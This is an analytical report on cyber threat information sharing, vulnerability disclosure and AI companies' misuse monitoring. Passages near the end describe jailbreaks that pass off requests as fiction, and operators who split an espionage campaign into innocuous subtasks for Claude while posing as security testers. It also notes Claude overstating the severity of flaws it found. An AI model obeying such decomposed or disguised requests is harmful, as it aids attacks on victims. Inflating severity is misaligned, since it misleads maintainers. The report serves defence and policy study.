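Suppose an employee at a mid-sized bank opens an invoice that installs malicious software. The bank's security team finds the file, computes its hash and notes the address of the server it contacted. The team sends both to the finance ISAC with a short description, and may ask it to withhold the bank's name.

The ISAC's analysts remove details that would identify the bank, its staff or its customers, such as the employee's email address. They also compare the report with others. If two more members have reported the same server that week, someone is probably attacking the whole sector. Because the analysts know which member sent each report, they can spot duplicates.

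The analysts then mark the alert to show how far recipients may pass it on. Many centers use the Traffic Light Protocol, a voluntary color code. Red information stays with the people who receive it directly. Recipients may share amber information with colleagues and clients who need it to protect themselves, green information with the wider security community, and clear information with anyone. A bank will report more candidly if it can count on a strict marking, but that marking may keep the warning from a hospital that faces the same attacker.

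Finally, the center sends the alert, usually as a written notice for people and a list of indicators that security software can load. Members search their own records for the server, block it and tell the center what they found. Governing reports that on Election Day in 2024, the cybersecurity director for Maine's secretary of state received warnings about harmful websites, and the office blocked the sites before they could attack its systems.

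Information-sharing centers depend on members being willing to report. At a security conference in 2026, Denise Anderson, who runs the health ISAC, recalled that banks were at first reluctant to put their names to what they shared. She said the finance ISAC made sharing easier, and members shared more once they saw who else was doing it (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). She also described a 2012 attack in which Iran-linked hackers, who were flooding large US banks with traffic, mistook a small Midwestern bank for one of their targets because it had a similar name. Other members sent staff to help it restart. As the head of an ISAC, Anderson is likely to remember successes, but her examples show that members sometimes do more than self-interest requires.

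The health ISAC is looking at whether AI could speed up its analysts' work and get alerts out faster. Pam Lindemoen of the retail ISAC worried that automated analysis would flood members with poor alerts and obscure where the information came from. Members who stop trusting the alerts have less reason to read them or report threats.

### Why members hold back

Economists noticed early that an ISAC asks firms to give away something they paid for. Gordon and colleagues model two firms, each of which chooses how much to spend on security. Spending lowers a firm's chance of a breach, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Call the firms' spending *x*₁ and *x*₂, and let θ be the fraction of its security knowledge that a firm shares. In the simplest version of the model, firm 1 is as well protected as if it had spent *x*₁ + θ*x*₂ by itself. It chooses *x*₁ to minimise its total expected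 cost:

*P*(*x*₁ + θ*x*₂) × *L* + *x*₁

Here *P* is the probability of a breach and *L* is the loss it would cause. Suppose two firms would each spend $100,000 on their own, and they agree to share half of what they learn. Each then spends about $66,700 and gets about $33,300 worth of protection from its partner, so both are as safe as before.

Sharing therefore makes security cheaper, but firms may keep all the savings instead of becoming safer. Gordon and colleagues show that under other assumptions about breaches, sharing can make a firm safer or less safe. In one of their examples, a firm cuts its spending so much that its chance of a breach rises from 0.185 to 0.194 percent. Its total expected cost still falls, as it does in every version of the model, if someone makes both firms keep sharing.

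Without enforcement, the agreement falls apart. If firm 1 stops sharing while firm 2 continues, firm 2 must protect itself alone and spends $100,000. Firm 1 still receives $50,000 worth of protection, so it needs to spend only $50,000, about $16,700 less than under the agreement. Firm 2 can make the same calculation, so the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything and both spend $100,000. This problem, called free-riding, also affects how much firms spend when they do share. Even if both share half as promised, an extra dollar of firm 1's spending would give firm 2 about 50 cents' worth of protection, which firm 1 has no reason to count. Both firms therefore spend less than would be best for the two together.

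The little evidence available in 2003 fitted this pessimism. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48 percent of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 percent said it notified an ISAC. They suggest charging each member for the losses that other members suffer, minus a fixed subsidy, so that a firm gains by preventing breaches at other firms. To set the charge, the ISAC would need to know every member's potential losses and chance of a breach, which firms are unlikely to disclose. Gordon and colleagues also suggest regulation, government-backed insurance, and subsidies tied to how much a member shares.

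Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, are more hopeful because their model includes customers. In their model, two competing firms choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set prices. Sharing carries a risk of leaks. In January 2003 the security company NGSS cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting center, claiming that CERT had passed on its confidential reports of software flaws. But sharing can also make customers trust the whole industry more, so both firms sell more and compete less on price. When this effect is large enough, one firm's sharing encourages the other to share too. The benefit is greater when the firms are larger and customers can switch between them more easily.

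The two papers disagree mainly about how a firm's shared knowledge affects its rival. If it mostly reassures customers, both firms gain. If it mostly lowers the rival's cost per sale, the rival can cut its prices, and Gal-Or and Ghose find that free-riding can return. Even when ISAC members coordinate to maximise their joint profits, they share less than would be best for society. Neither paper has real data, and both end with a call for it.

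County election offices fit neither model well. They don't compete for customers, so they have less reason than a bank to hide a breach. Many have almost no money for security, so they have little information to share and much to gain from receiving it. A center funded by dues would charge them or leave them out. But leaving a county out saves little, because sending one more alert costs almost nothing, and the other members lose any report the county might have made. This is the best economic argument for public funding of the election and multi-state centers, and it is weaker for a center whose members are large banks.

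### The federal government's automated exchange

In 2016 CISA's parent department started a free service, Automated Indicator Sharing, that passes indicators between computers in close to real time. Federal agencies, states, companies, ISACs and foreign partners can all join. It carries cyber threat indicators and "defensive measures", which are techniques for stopping an attack. The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, audits the system every two years. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives the yearly totals:

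| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The amount of information shared did not fall in proportion to the number of participants. Sharing fell by only 18 percent in 2021, when half the participants left, but by 92 percent in 2022, when few more did. The 2022 drop was larger because one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped sharing. The inspector general's 2024 audit attributed the agency's decision to unspecified security concerns, according to The Record. The audit also blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep the participants who supply data.

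The recovery in 2024 depended just as heavily on one contributor. A private cybersecurity platform joined that March and added more than 4 million items to each of the two main collections, 89 percent of the public one and 83 percent of the federal one. Without its contributions, the year's total would have been at most about 2.3 million. Most of the other 104 participants mainly received information, which fits the free-riding that the economists described. However, the auditors attributed the 2022 collapse to one agency's security concerns and CISA's neglect of recruitment, problems that better management might have fixed.

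These figures don't measure how many attacks the exchange stopped. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the overall quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, so quality was a problem even in the busiest year. For the 2025 audit, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only 10 replied, none of them federal agencies. Those 10 found the service useful, but they may well be its most satisfied users. The service costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. CISA has been working since September 2024 on a new strategy to recruit participants and measure quality.

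### The legal cover

A company considering whether to share an indicator may worry that a customer will sue it for examining traffic on its network, that a regulator will treat cooperation with a competitor as collusion, or that a journalist will obtain the report through a public-records request. The 2015 information-sharing law addresses all three concerns. It lets companies and other non-federal bodies share indicators and defensive measures with one another or with the government for cybersecurity purposes. It protects them from lawsuits over specified kinds of monitoring and sharing, as EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) explains. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat.

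The law's definition of an indicator covers technical evidence of attacks on computer systems. The false password-reset page in the Marsh example would qualify. The prompts used to get a chatbot to write comments "by Americans" probably would not, because posting a fake comment doesn't involve attacking a computer system. The law therefore gives little help to an AI company that wants to report a covert influence campaign, and a proposed ISAC for AI companies would have the same problem.

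The law expired on 30 September 2025. Congress has since revived it for short periods but let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest extension became law on 2 September 2026 and runs only to 11 December. Firms can still share information during a lapse, but at their own legal risk, and CISA officials told the inspector general that they expected sharing to fall. CISA said it had no immediate plan to close its automated exchange if that happened.

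Short extensions are also a problem because a company that signs a sharing agreement for several years cannot tell whether its protection will last as long. In November 2026, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to extend the law through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). They hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the homeland security committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech. The dispute over censorship of Americans' posts is now delaying the renewal of a law about sharing server addresses and file fingerprints.

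Companies also lost a place to talk to the government in private. US law generally requires committees that advise federal agencies to meet in public. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council was exempt, so an electricity company could describe a weakness in its network to officials and competitors without revealing it to attackers. The Department of Homeland Security abolished the council in March 2025. *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026) describes a backlash from experts and infrastructure operators.

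The replacement, ANCHOR-CI, came about 16 months later. Edwards (2026) reported in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* on 2 July that CISA had set it up to expand information sharing and improve coordination with industry, but Geller still called it a proposal on 14 July. It is too new to have a track record, and companies will probably judge it by how well it keeps their disclosures private.

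### The election center before and after the cut

The loss of federal funding for the election ISAC is close to a natural experiment, because a sudden outside change lets observers compare before and after. Members had not left the ISAC. CISA ended the funding and told state officials that the Center for Internet Security could continue without it, according to Votebeat's *U.S. agency has stopped supporting states on election security, official confirms* (2025). The Center for Internet Security at first announced on its website that it no longer supported the election ISAC, but later kept it going in a reduced form.

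A week later CISA cut the multi-state ISAC too. It valued the cuts at about $10 million a year, less than half of what it gave the two centers, and said that CISA already offered the same threat intelligence and incident response itself, Nextgov/FCW's *What's next for cybersecurity, election info sharing?* reported. The remaining federal money stopped on 30 September. The center introduced membership fees in June, and by late 2025 the picture looked like this:

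| | Before March 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Free or low-cost | Paid membership, about $1,000 for a small office |
| Reach | 18,000 members in the multi-state ISAC | About half the states and 3,000 local bodies paying; 500 election offices signed up |
| Election Day | Live national situation room | Written updates every two hours |
| Threat information from the government | Yes | Yes |

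The fall in reach is probably smaller than it looks. A state can buy a membership that covers its towns and counties, and John Gilligan, president of the Center for Internet Security, told Governing that the center was still serving members that had not paid. He expected to reduce services eventually for those with no plans to pay, and he hoped the fees would push states to work more closely with their local governments. Still, 500 is about one in twenty of the roughly 10,000 local election jurisdictions in the United States, many of which are tiny.

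The fees were also hardest on the members with the least money. Paul Lux, the election ISAC's chair and a Florida county's elections supervisor, said that finding another $1,000 was "nearly impossible" for some offices. Many states had already set their budgets when the fees began. Washington Secretary of State Steve Hobbs warned that securing local networks without federal support would cost his state three times as much. County governments also worried about insurance, because insurers require certain protections that some counties had received from the multi-state ISAC.

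The clearest loss of service was the live situation room, which ran on a platform the Department of Homeland Security had provided. Maine held a statewide referendum in 2025, and its secretary of state, Shenna Bellows, said the state had no way to join a national situation room for the first time. A written update every two hours can still warn an office about a dangerous website, but it is much less useful during a bomb threat, when a county needs to know within minutes whether its neighbours have received the same threat.

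CISA's argument that the centers duplicated its own work has some merit, since it still offered security assessments to election offices. But Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, complained of "complete radio silence" from all but one of CISA's staff. Votebeat found that the agency missed security tours in eight of the state's 15 counties. Rita Reynolds of the National Association of Counties argued that some overlap is useful because one tool may catch what another misses.

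The experiment has weaknesses. No similar group of election offices kept its free service, so there is nothing to compare with the offices that lost it. CISA withdrew its own staff in the same weeks, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Membership and services are also easier to count than attacks prevented. The experiment does show that dues did not quickly replace federal money for a center whose members include poor and tiny offices. Most officials in the Brennan Center's 2026 survey said that state or local money had not replaced it either.

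Congress tried to reverse the cut. The report accompanying the homeland security budget, which became law on 30 April 2026, directed CISA to continue the election-security activities it had funded in 2024, including the election ISAC and an election security adviser in each region. In their letter of 2 September (Office of Senator Padilla, 2026), Padilla and Morelle complained that none of the more than $39.6 million for election security had reached the center. The money was for a range of election-security work, as NPR pointed out, so the center was never due the full sum. CISA did not immediately respond to NPR. Padilla and Morelle also wrote that the paid model could not reach communities that had not joined or could not afford to, and that the United States was at war with Iran, which had reportedly attacked American water systems.

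Later that month CISA published an election security plan with guidance on protecting voter registration databases and voting machines (Coker, 2026, *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms*). Some election officials said the renewed help had come too late to prepare for the midterms (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*), although Arizona still planned to accept federal help on Election Day. Trust may take even longer to return. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Nextgov/FCW that state and local officials did not trust the federal government at all on this subject in 2017, and that changing this took a deliberate effort.

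### A European center for influence operations

Civil-society groups in Europe have applied the same model to covert political campaigns. In February 2023, the European Union's diplomatic service proposed an ISAC for what it calls foreign information manipulation and interference, or FIMI. The resulting FIMI-ISAC brings together research and fact-checking organisations such as EU DisinfoLab, Debunk.org and Alliance4Europe. During the 2025 German and Polish elections, its members pooled their findings about foreign campaigns and published joint assessments.

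The groups use a shared catalogue of techniques to describe campaigns by their behaviour, such as cloning a newspaper's website or coordinating fake accounts. Organisations that have studied different languages or platforms can then see that they may be looking at the same operators. This approach also avoids some of the trouble that American election officials ran into, because an analyst can report a cloned website without judging whether the opinions on it are acceptable.

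The FIMI-ISAC's members monitor influence campaigns more than they are targeted by them. A bank that receives an alert from the finance ISAC can block the malicious server on its own, but a research group that learns of a cloned newspaper has to persuade a platform, a web host or a public authority to act. Members also work mostly from public material, so they can usually find the fake site and the accounts promoting it but not the chatbot prompts, login records or payments behind them.

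## What does software vulnerability disclosure teach?

Someone who finds a software flaw is in much the same position as a research group that finds a cloned newspaper, because only the software's maintainers can fix it for everyone. Over more than 25 years, the software industry has built a routine for getting such findings to people who can act on them. Private companies do most of the work, and the US government pays for the shared list of flaws at its center. In April 2025, the government came within hours of letting the contract for that list lapse. A year later, AI models were finding flaws faster than people could fix them.

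### From private report to public number

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Suppose a researcher notices that a PDF reader runs hidden commands when it opens a certain kind of damaged file. If she publishes the flaw at once, criminals can use it before a fix exists. If she tells only the company that makes the software, it may leave the flaw unfixed, since repairs cost money and most customers would never know. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, she tells the company privately and publishes once it has released a fix or a deadline has passed. In July 2026 CISA, the US National Security Agency and partners in Japan, Britain and the Netherlands issued guidance on setting up such programmes, as Jamison (2026) reported in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*.

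Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives one company's deadlines for publishing the software flaws it reports. The limit is 90 days for flaws reported before January 2027. For later ones, Anthropic aims to publish after 30 days if the severity is critical or high and after 45 days otherwise, or sooner if a patch comes out. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the limit drops to seven days. If a maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Once a patch exists, the company generally holds back the full technical details for another 30 days to give users time to install it.

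The flaw also needs a name, so the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives software flaws shared public numbers. For example, CVE-2026-5194 is a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that could let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Anthropic (2026) lists it among the flaws its models found.

Giving each software flaw a common number prevents serious confusion. If a hospital's scanning software reports a flaw under one name and the patch notes use another, the hospital's staff cannot tell whether the patch fixes their problem. In a post quoted by eSecurity Planet, former CISA director Jen Easterly compared losing the list of numbered flaws to "tearing out the card catalog from every library at once".

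A CVE record establishes that a flaw exists, but not how urgent it is. The standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and lists of affected products. NIST slowed that work sharply in February 2024 and built up a backlog, and in April 2025 it stopped giving priority to flaws published before 2018. That same month, The Stack wrote that the database was arguably in a worse crisis than the CVE programme. In August 2026, NIST was asking the public how to modernise the database, according to *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization* (Edwards, 2026). CISA adds some of the same information through its own service, and security companies sell their assessments.

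| Job | Who does it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Researchers, security firms, AI companies, the maker's staff | The finder or an employer, sometimes the maker through a reward |
| Issuing the number | More than 530 authorised organisations | Each organisation |
| Running the list | MITRE, a non-profit research organisation | CISA |
| Adding severity data | NIST, CISA, security companies, the number's issuer | Taxpayers and the companies' customers |
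| Writing the fix | The software's maker or volunteer maintainers | The maker, or for much free software nobody |
| Installing the fix | Every user | Every user |

### Companies that number their own flaws

The CVE programme dates from 1999. It now relies on CVE Numbering Authorities, which are software companies, research groups and national agencies that may issue CVE numbers within an agreed area. A software company usually covers its own products, since no central staff could know every product. The programme had 502 of these issuers at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), and more than 530 by August. Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) credits their number and variety with letting the programme keep pace as flaws multiplied.

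The arrangement also lets a company decide which of its own mistakes go on the public record. OpenAI (2025), which issues CVE numbers for its own products, assigns them to important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes but generally not to flaws on its own servers. That makes some sense, since users have nothing to install when a company repairs its own server, but it leaves outsiders with no count of how often such flaws occur. An AI company that monitors misuse of its own models has a similar choice about what to publish, with fewer checks on that choice. In the CVE system, organisations called Roots oversee groups of issuers and the quality of their records, and issuers of last resort can number a publicly known flaw that no other issuer covers.

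A board of 21 members and three liaisons guides the programme. Tod Beardsley has sat on it since 2017 and used to work at CISA. In a post for his employer, the security firm runZero (2026), he explains that CISA holds three of the 24 places and cannot appoint the rest. He thinks the agency still has outsized influence because it pays for everything.

### The near-lapse of April 2025

On 15 April 2025, MITRE told the CVE programme's board that federal funding for the programme would run out the next day. It warned that a break in service would damage national vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure, MeriTalk reported. Late that night, CISA extended the contract, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The Stack understood that the extension would last only 11 months.

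CISA later insisted that there had been no funding problem, only "a contract administration issue". Another official blamed a broad internal review of contracts for the delay. If that is right, nobody in the government had decided to stop paying for the list, which defenders use worldwide, and the paperwork was late. A public function can also disappear because of late paperwork, and outside users cannot tell an oversight from a policy until the deadline passes.

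Alternatives appeared within a day or so. Several board members announced a CVE Foundation, a non-profit meant to reduce the programme's dependence on one government. Luxembourg's incident response center launched a decentralised numbering system called GCVE. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs a European Vulnerability Database, but it uses CVE numbers and does not compete with them.

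Such alternatives risk giving one flaw several names, which CVE exists to prevent. ENISA has instead taken on a larger role in the shared system. It became an issuer in 2024 and a Root in November 2025, and has since been bringing European organisations under its supervision. In August 2026, ENISA official Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho said the agency wanted to become a top-level Root, on a par with CISA and MITRE. About a fifth of all issuers are European. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who then ran CISA's vulnerability response branch, supported the growth in foreign participation.

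CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated their contract. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) cites sources who said the programme appears to have moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. In January 2026 the board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to minutes quoted by CSO (2026). This is reassuring, but it relies on unnamed sources and on assurances from the agency that nearly missed the deadline.

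Two House Democrats, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would write the CVE programme into law. Its funding would no longer expire at the end of each year, and a new 15-member board would set policy, with the CISA director appointing the rotating members. The amendment had not reached a vote in the full House by August. Cerkovnik welcomed legal recognition but feared that the rules would be too rigid for a programme that AI was changing. Beardsley wants a board with real authority. He also worries that foreign partners will start their own numbering systems if CVE openly becomes part of the US government, though he notes that other countries cooperate willingly with NASA.

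The month before the scare, CISA had ended its funding for the election ISAC, and it did not restore it. The two cases involved different sums and different politics. Almost every large company and government agency uses CVE numbers, so a lapse would have hurt many powerful organisations at once, and no one had accused the list of censoring Americans. County election offices lacked both advantages. A public service seems more likely to survive a review when its users are rich and its work has nothing to do with speech, which is a bad sign for shared detection of influence operations.

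### AI finds more flaws than people can fix

Issuers recorded 48,171 flaws in 2025. In February 2026 FIRST, an association of incident response teams, forecast about 50,000 for the year, and in April Jerry Gamblin, then an engineer at Cisco, forecast 70,135. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 93,450 by 9 November, well above both forecasts. New records averaged about 174 a day until mid-April and about 360 a day from then until November. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that by August the software platform GitHub alone had issued more than 7,000 numbers and CISA's response team was handling between 360 and 400 cases at a time.

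AI probably explains much of this rise, but not all. Epoch AI, a research group, looked at 21 major organisations, such as Microsoft, Apple and Linux, to avoid counting careless reports from less reputable sources. It concluded that easier discovery almost certainly accounts for some of the increase, but allowed for other causes. At a forum in July, Gamblin said that more organisations now issue numbers, so more flaws that once went unrecorded get a record (CVE Program, 2026). He objected to talk of an "apocalypse" and said that only a small fraction of published flaws call for urgent action.

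The best-documented AI effort is Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Since 7 April 2026 it has given selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes a running count of what happens to the results. These were the figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
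| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported it to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

The rows are not successive stages of one process, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went directly to maintainers without the outside firms' check. Those reports may include false alarms. Meanwhile, many flaws that the firms had confirmed had not yet been reported, because Anthropic and its partners lacked the capacity.

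*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a harsh assessment by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of findings, he counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. The ledger had gained 4,613 entries since early September but only 15 fixes. More than 1,650 entries were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419.

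Garrity compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which makes the result look worse than it is, because maintainers could not have fixed flaws that nobody had told them about. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, a German check of the figures, also points out that Anthropic counts 629 fixes when it includes those from maintainers who never replied. That is about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the project as a whole had verified at least 129,000 flaws.

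One in eight is still a low rate, and it burdens volunteers most. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free program that many other products use to transfer data. He received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed 34 by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine were still awaiting a verdict.

Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only if they are filed as public issues, because of what the project calls an "avalanche" of such reports. Part of the problem is exaggerated severity. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

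Participants across the July forum said that reports now look professional even when they are wrong, so checking them takes longer. Participants also repeatedly mentioned burnout. AI helps with fixes too, at least for organisations that can afford it. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80 percent of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no human changes, though people still reviewed them. Open-source maintainers tended to report little relief from automation.

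In October, Anthropic responded with a scanner that maintainers can request and whose results they check themselves. Anthropic also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Garrity objects that this moves the work of checking onto the volunteers the project promised to help. Cornelißen's own small service checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. The comparison is rough, since a service that reports so few flaws can choose easy cases.

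VulnCheck traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic and found that attackers had so far exploited two of the flaws. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was oversold. But the low number could also mean that disclosure is working, since maintainers are told first so that they can repair flaws before attackers learn of them.

### A larger part for AI companies

A week after Glasswing began, Cerkovnik told a conference in Arizona that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE programme. Johannes Clos of ENISA agreed that Anthropic was a natural candidate to issue CVE numbers. However, he would have preferred AI companies to disclose what such models can do before putting them on the market. Cerkovnik has since left her post (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

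The CVE Program has turned the idea into a six-month trial. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* allows selected AI companies to assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models find in other people's software. A person must validate each finding, and the company must supply evidence that others can reproduce. If the software's maker issues its own numbers, the AI company may not issue one. Otherwise, the AI company must tell the maker, who can request a number from any issuer, and may publish one itself only after 72 hours. The trial ends with a formal review, after which the programme can change or drop it.

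These rules give AI companies a public role while leaving the first decision to whoever bears the consequences. They also address a problem that more data alone would not solve. CISA published a plan in September to improve the quality of CVE records, but experts complained that it left out software identifiers and withheld the baseline figures needed to measure progress, as Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*.

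### Flaws in the AI models themselves

The trial does not cover flaws in how AI models behave. OpenAI's numbering policy excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and other unwanted behaviour. The company takes such reports through separate channels. A student who discovers that a chatbot will write fake voters' comments if she calls them "dialogue for a novel" can therefore tell one company, but she has no shared list for warning the others.

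That gap matters because the same trick often works on several companies' models. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) propose closing it with practices borrowed from software security. They want a standard form for reporting AI flaws, so that companies can reproduce the flaws and sort the reports more easily. They also want disclosure programmes that cover far more than conventional bugs and include a safe harbor, a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. Finally, they call for a body or system that passes each report to every company the flaw may affect.

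A jailbreak is harder to record than a bug in a PDF reader. The model may refuse on one try and comply on the next, so a single failed attempt proves little. Retraining may block one wording but not a close variant, so a fix may be only partial. And the developer of an open-weight model cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded. Other developers could still use a shared record to test their own models.

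### From flaws to hostile users

Detecting AI-enabled threats mostly means finding people rather than software flaws, so some vulnerability disclosure practices transfer better than others. Shared public identifiers transfer fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI each exposed work by the Russian organisation Politology, on different continents. If both had filed their findings under one public identifier, a third company could have added its evidence without first agreeing on who was behind the operation, just as a CVE record identifies a flaw before anyone has settled its severity.

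But operations are harder to tell apart than software bugs. Anyone can rerun a test to see whether two reports describe the same bug, while judging whether two networks of fake accounts belong to one operator takes analysis, and the judgment may be wrong. Mistakenly treating two operators as one would attribute one group's conduct to another.

Deadlines need more adjustment. In software, a deadline puts pressure on a maker who would rather wait, and publication does little harm once users have installed the patch. An AI company that catches a hostile user holds the evidence itself, and no outside party sets a deadline for it to disclose. A short deadline for warning victims makes more sense than publishing everything after 30 days, because no patch would make the details harmless and the attackers would read them too. Anthropic's seven-day limit for flaws already under attack could be a model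 for such a rule. In the invented Marsh case, the aide needs to know about the stolen mailbox long before anyone publishes a report.

The largest difference is that reports about users concern people with rights. When an AI model reports a bug that doesn't exist, Stenberg loses an afternoon. When a company wrongly reports a user, that person may lose an account or have to explain private conversations to the police, and withdrawing the report later will not undo the harm. Software makers also get notice and a chance to answer before publication. Giving a suspected spy the same notice would let him destroy evidence, so someone outside the company has to test the case in his place. Anthropic pays six security firms to do this for software flaws. A reviewer of reports about users would have to read their conversations, which is a further intrusion.

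Anthropic's ledger has another feature worth copying. Before it reveals a flaw, the company publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the details, so that anyone can check that they match when they come out. An AI company could do the same with its evidence about an influence operation, and so prove months later that it had not adjusted its account to fit events. The hash would not show that the evidence was sound.

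Protection for people who look for flaws in good faith carries over only partly to AI-enabled threats. A safe harbor could cover a researcher who tests whether a chatbot will write propaganda, but it would not cover a company that shares a user's prompts with a competitor. The 2015 information-sharing law probably doesn't cover that sharing either.

Finally, the curl project's experience shows that too many reports can overwhelm the people who receive them. Anthropic's policy is to agree on a pace with a maintainer before sending large numbers of reports, and a company that detects misuse would need similar restraint. A county election office with two employees cannot sort through hundreds of unverified alerts any better than a volunteer programmer can, and it may miss the one about its own voter database.

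## What misuse do AI companies catch, and what do they miss?

An AI company has to find a hostile user among a very large number of ordinary ones before it can warn a county election office. This work is called misuse monitoring, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from the companies themselves, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI. It therefore matters how a company found each case and whether anyone else saw the same activity.

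### From a flagged request to a public report

Monitoring starts with classifiers, automated systems that read requests and replies and estimate whether they break the company's rules. On its most capable models, Anthropic immediately blocks some requests, such as those for ransomware or bulk data theft, according to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) by Guru, Moix and Klein, three of its staff. Requests that would help both attackers and defenders are harder to judge, because a hospital's security team also needs to test whether a stolen password would work. Anthropic runs a verification programme that lets professional defenders continue such work.

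A classifier that reads one request at a time can miss an attack split into small requests, so a company also needs to look at the whole account. Guru and colleagues score each account from 0 to 100 by adding the threat the user seems to pose, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. Security analysts traditionally multiply such factors. If a novice experimenting with a coding tool accidentally produces a program that can spread from machine to machine, his intent is zero, so multiplying gives a score of zero. Adding the factors still brings the account to an investigator's attention, but the total can't predict whether an attack would succeed.

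Investigators look for traits that accounts share, because closing one account does little if the same people hold fifty. Anthropic tied the French advertising agency's 70 or so fake news sites to a single account because the sites all ran on the same hosting setup. The prompts also specified the same format every time, including three or four internal links per article. In other operations, people reused nearly identical instruction files across hundreds of sessions, so they could produce matching propaganda without knowing one another.

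Human investigators then work out what the accounts were for, but they can review only what the company has stored. Under OpenAI's standard terms in 2025, the company kept prompts and outputs from businesses that built on its models for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Approved customers could have "zero data retention", which kept their content out of those logs. A classifier can still check this traffic as it passes, but investigators who receive a tip later have no logged content to search. Law firms and hospitals have good reasons to want this exemption, but it would also help hide what a thief did with a law firm's stolen login.

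Once investigators understand an operation, the company bans the accounts and improves its classifiers. It may also notify victims, other companies and the authorities, though when it should report a particular user to the police is a separate question. Publication comes last and is voluntary. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes operations it stopped as early as December 2025, so the public may have waited nine months to learn of some.

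### An espionage campaign that Claude mostly carried out

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators had built software that divided an attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. They also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. This deception worked for long enough to start the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the operation sent several requests a second.

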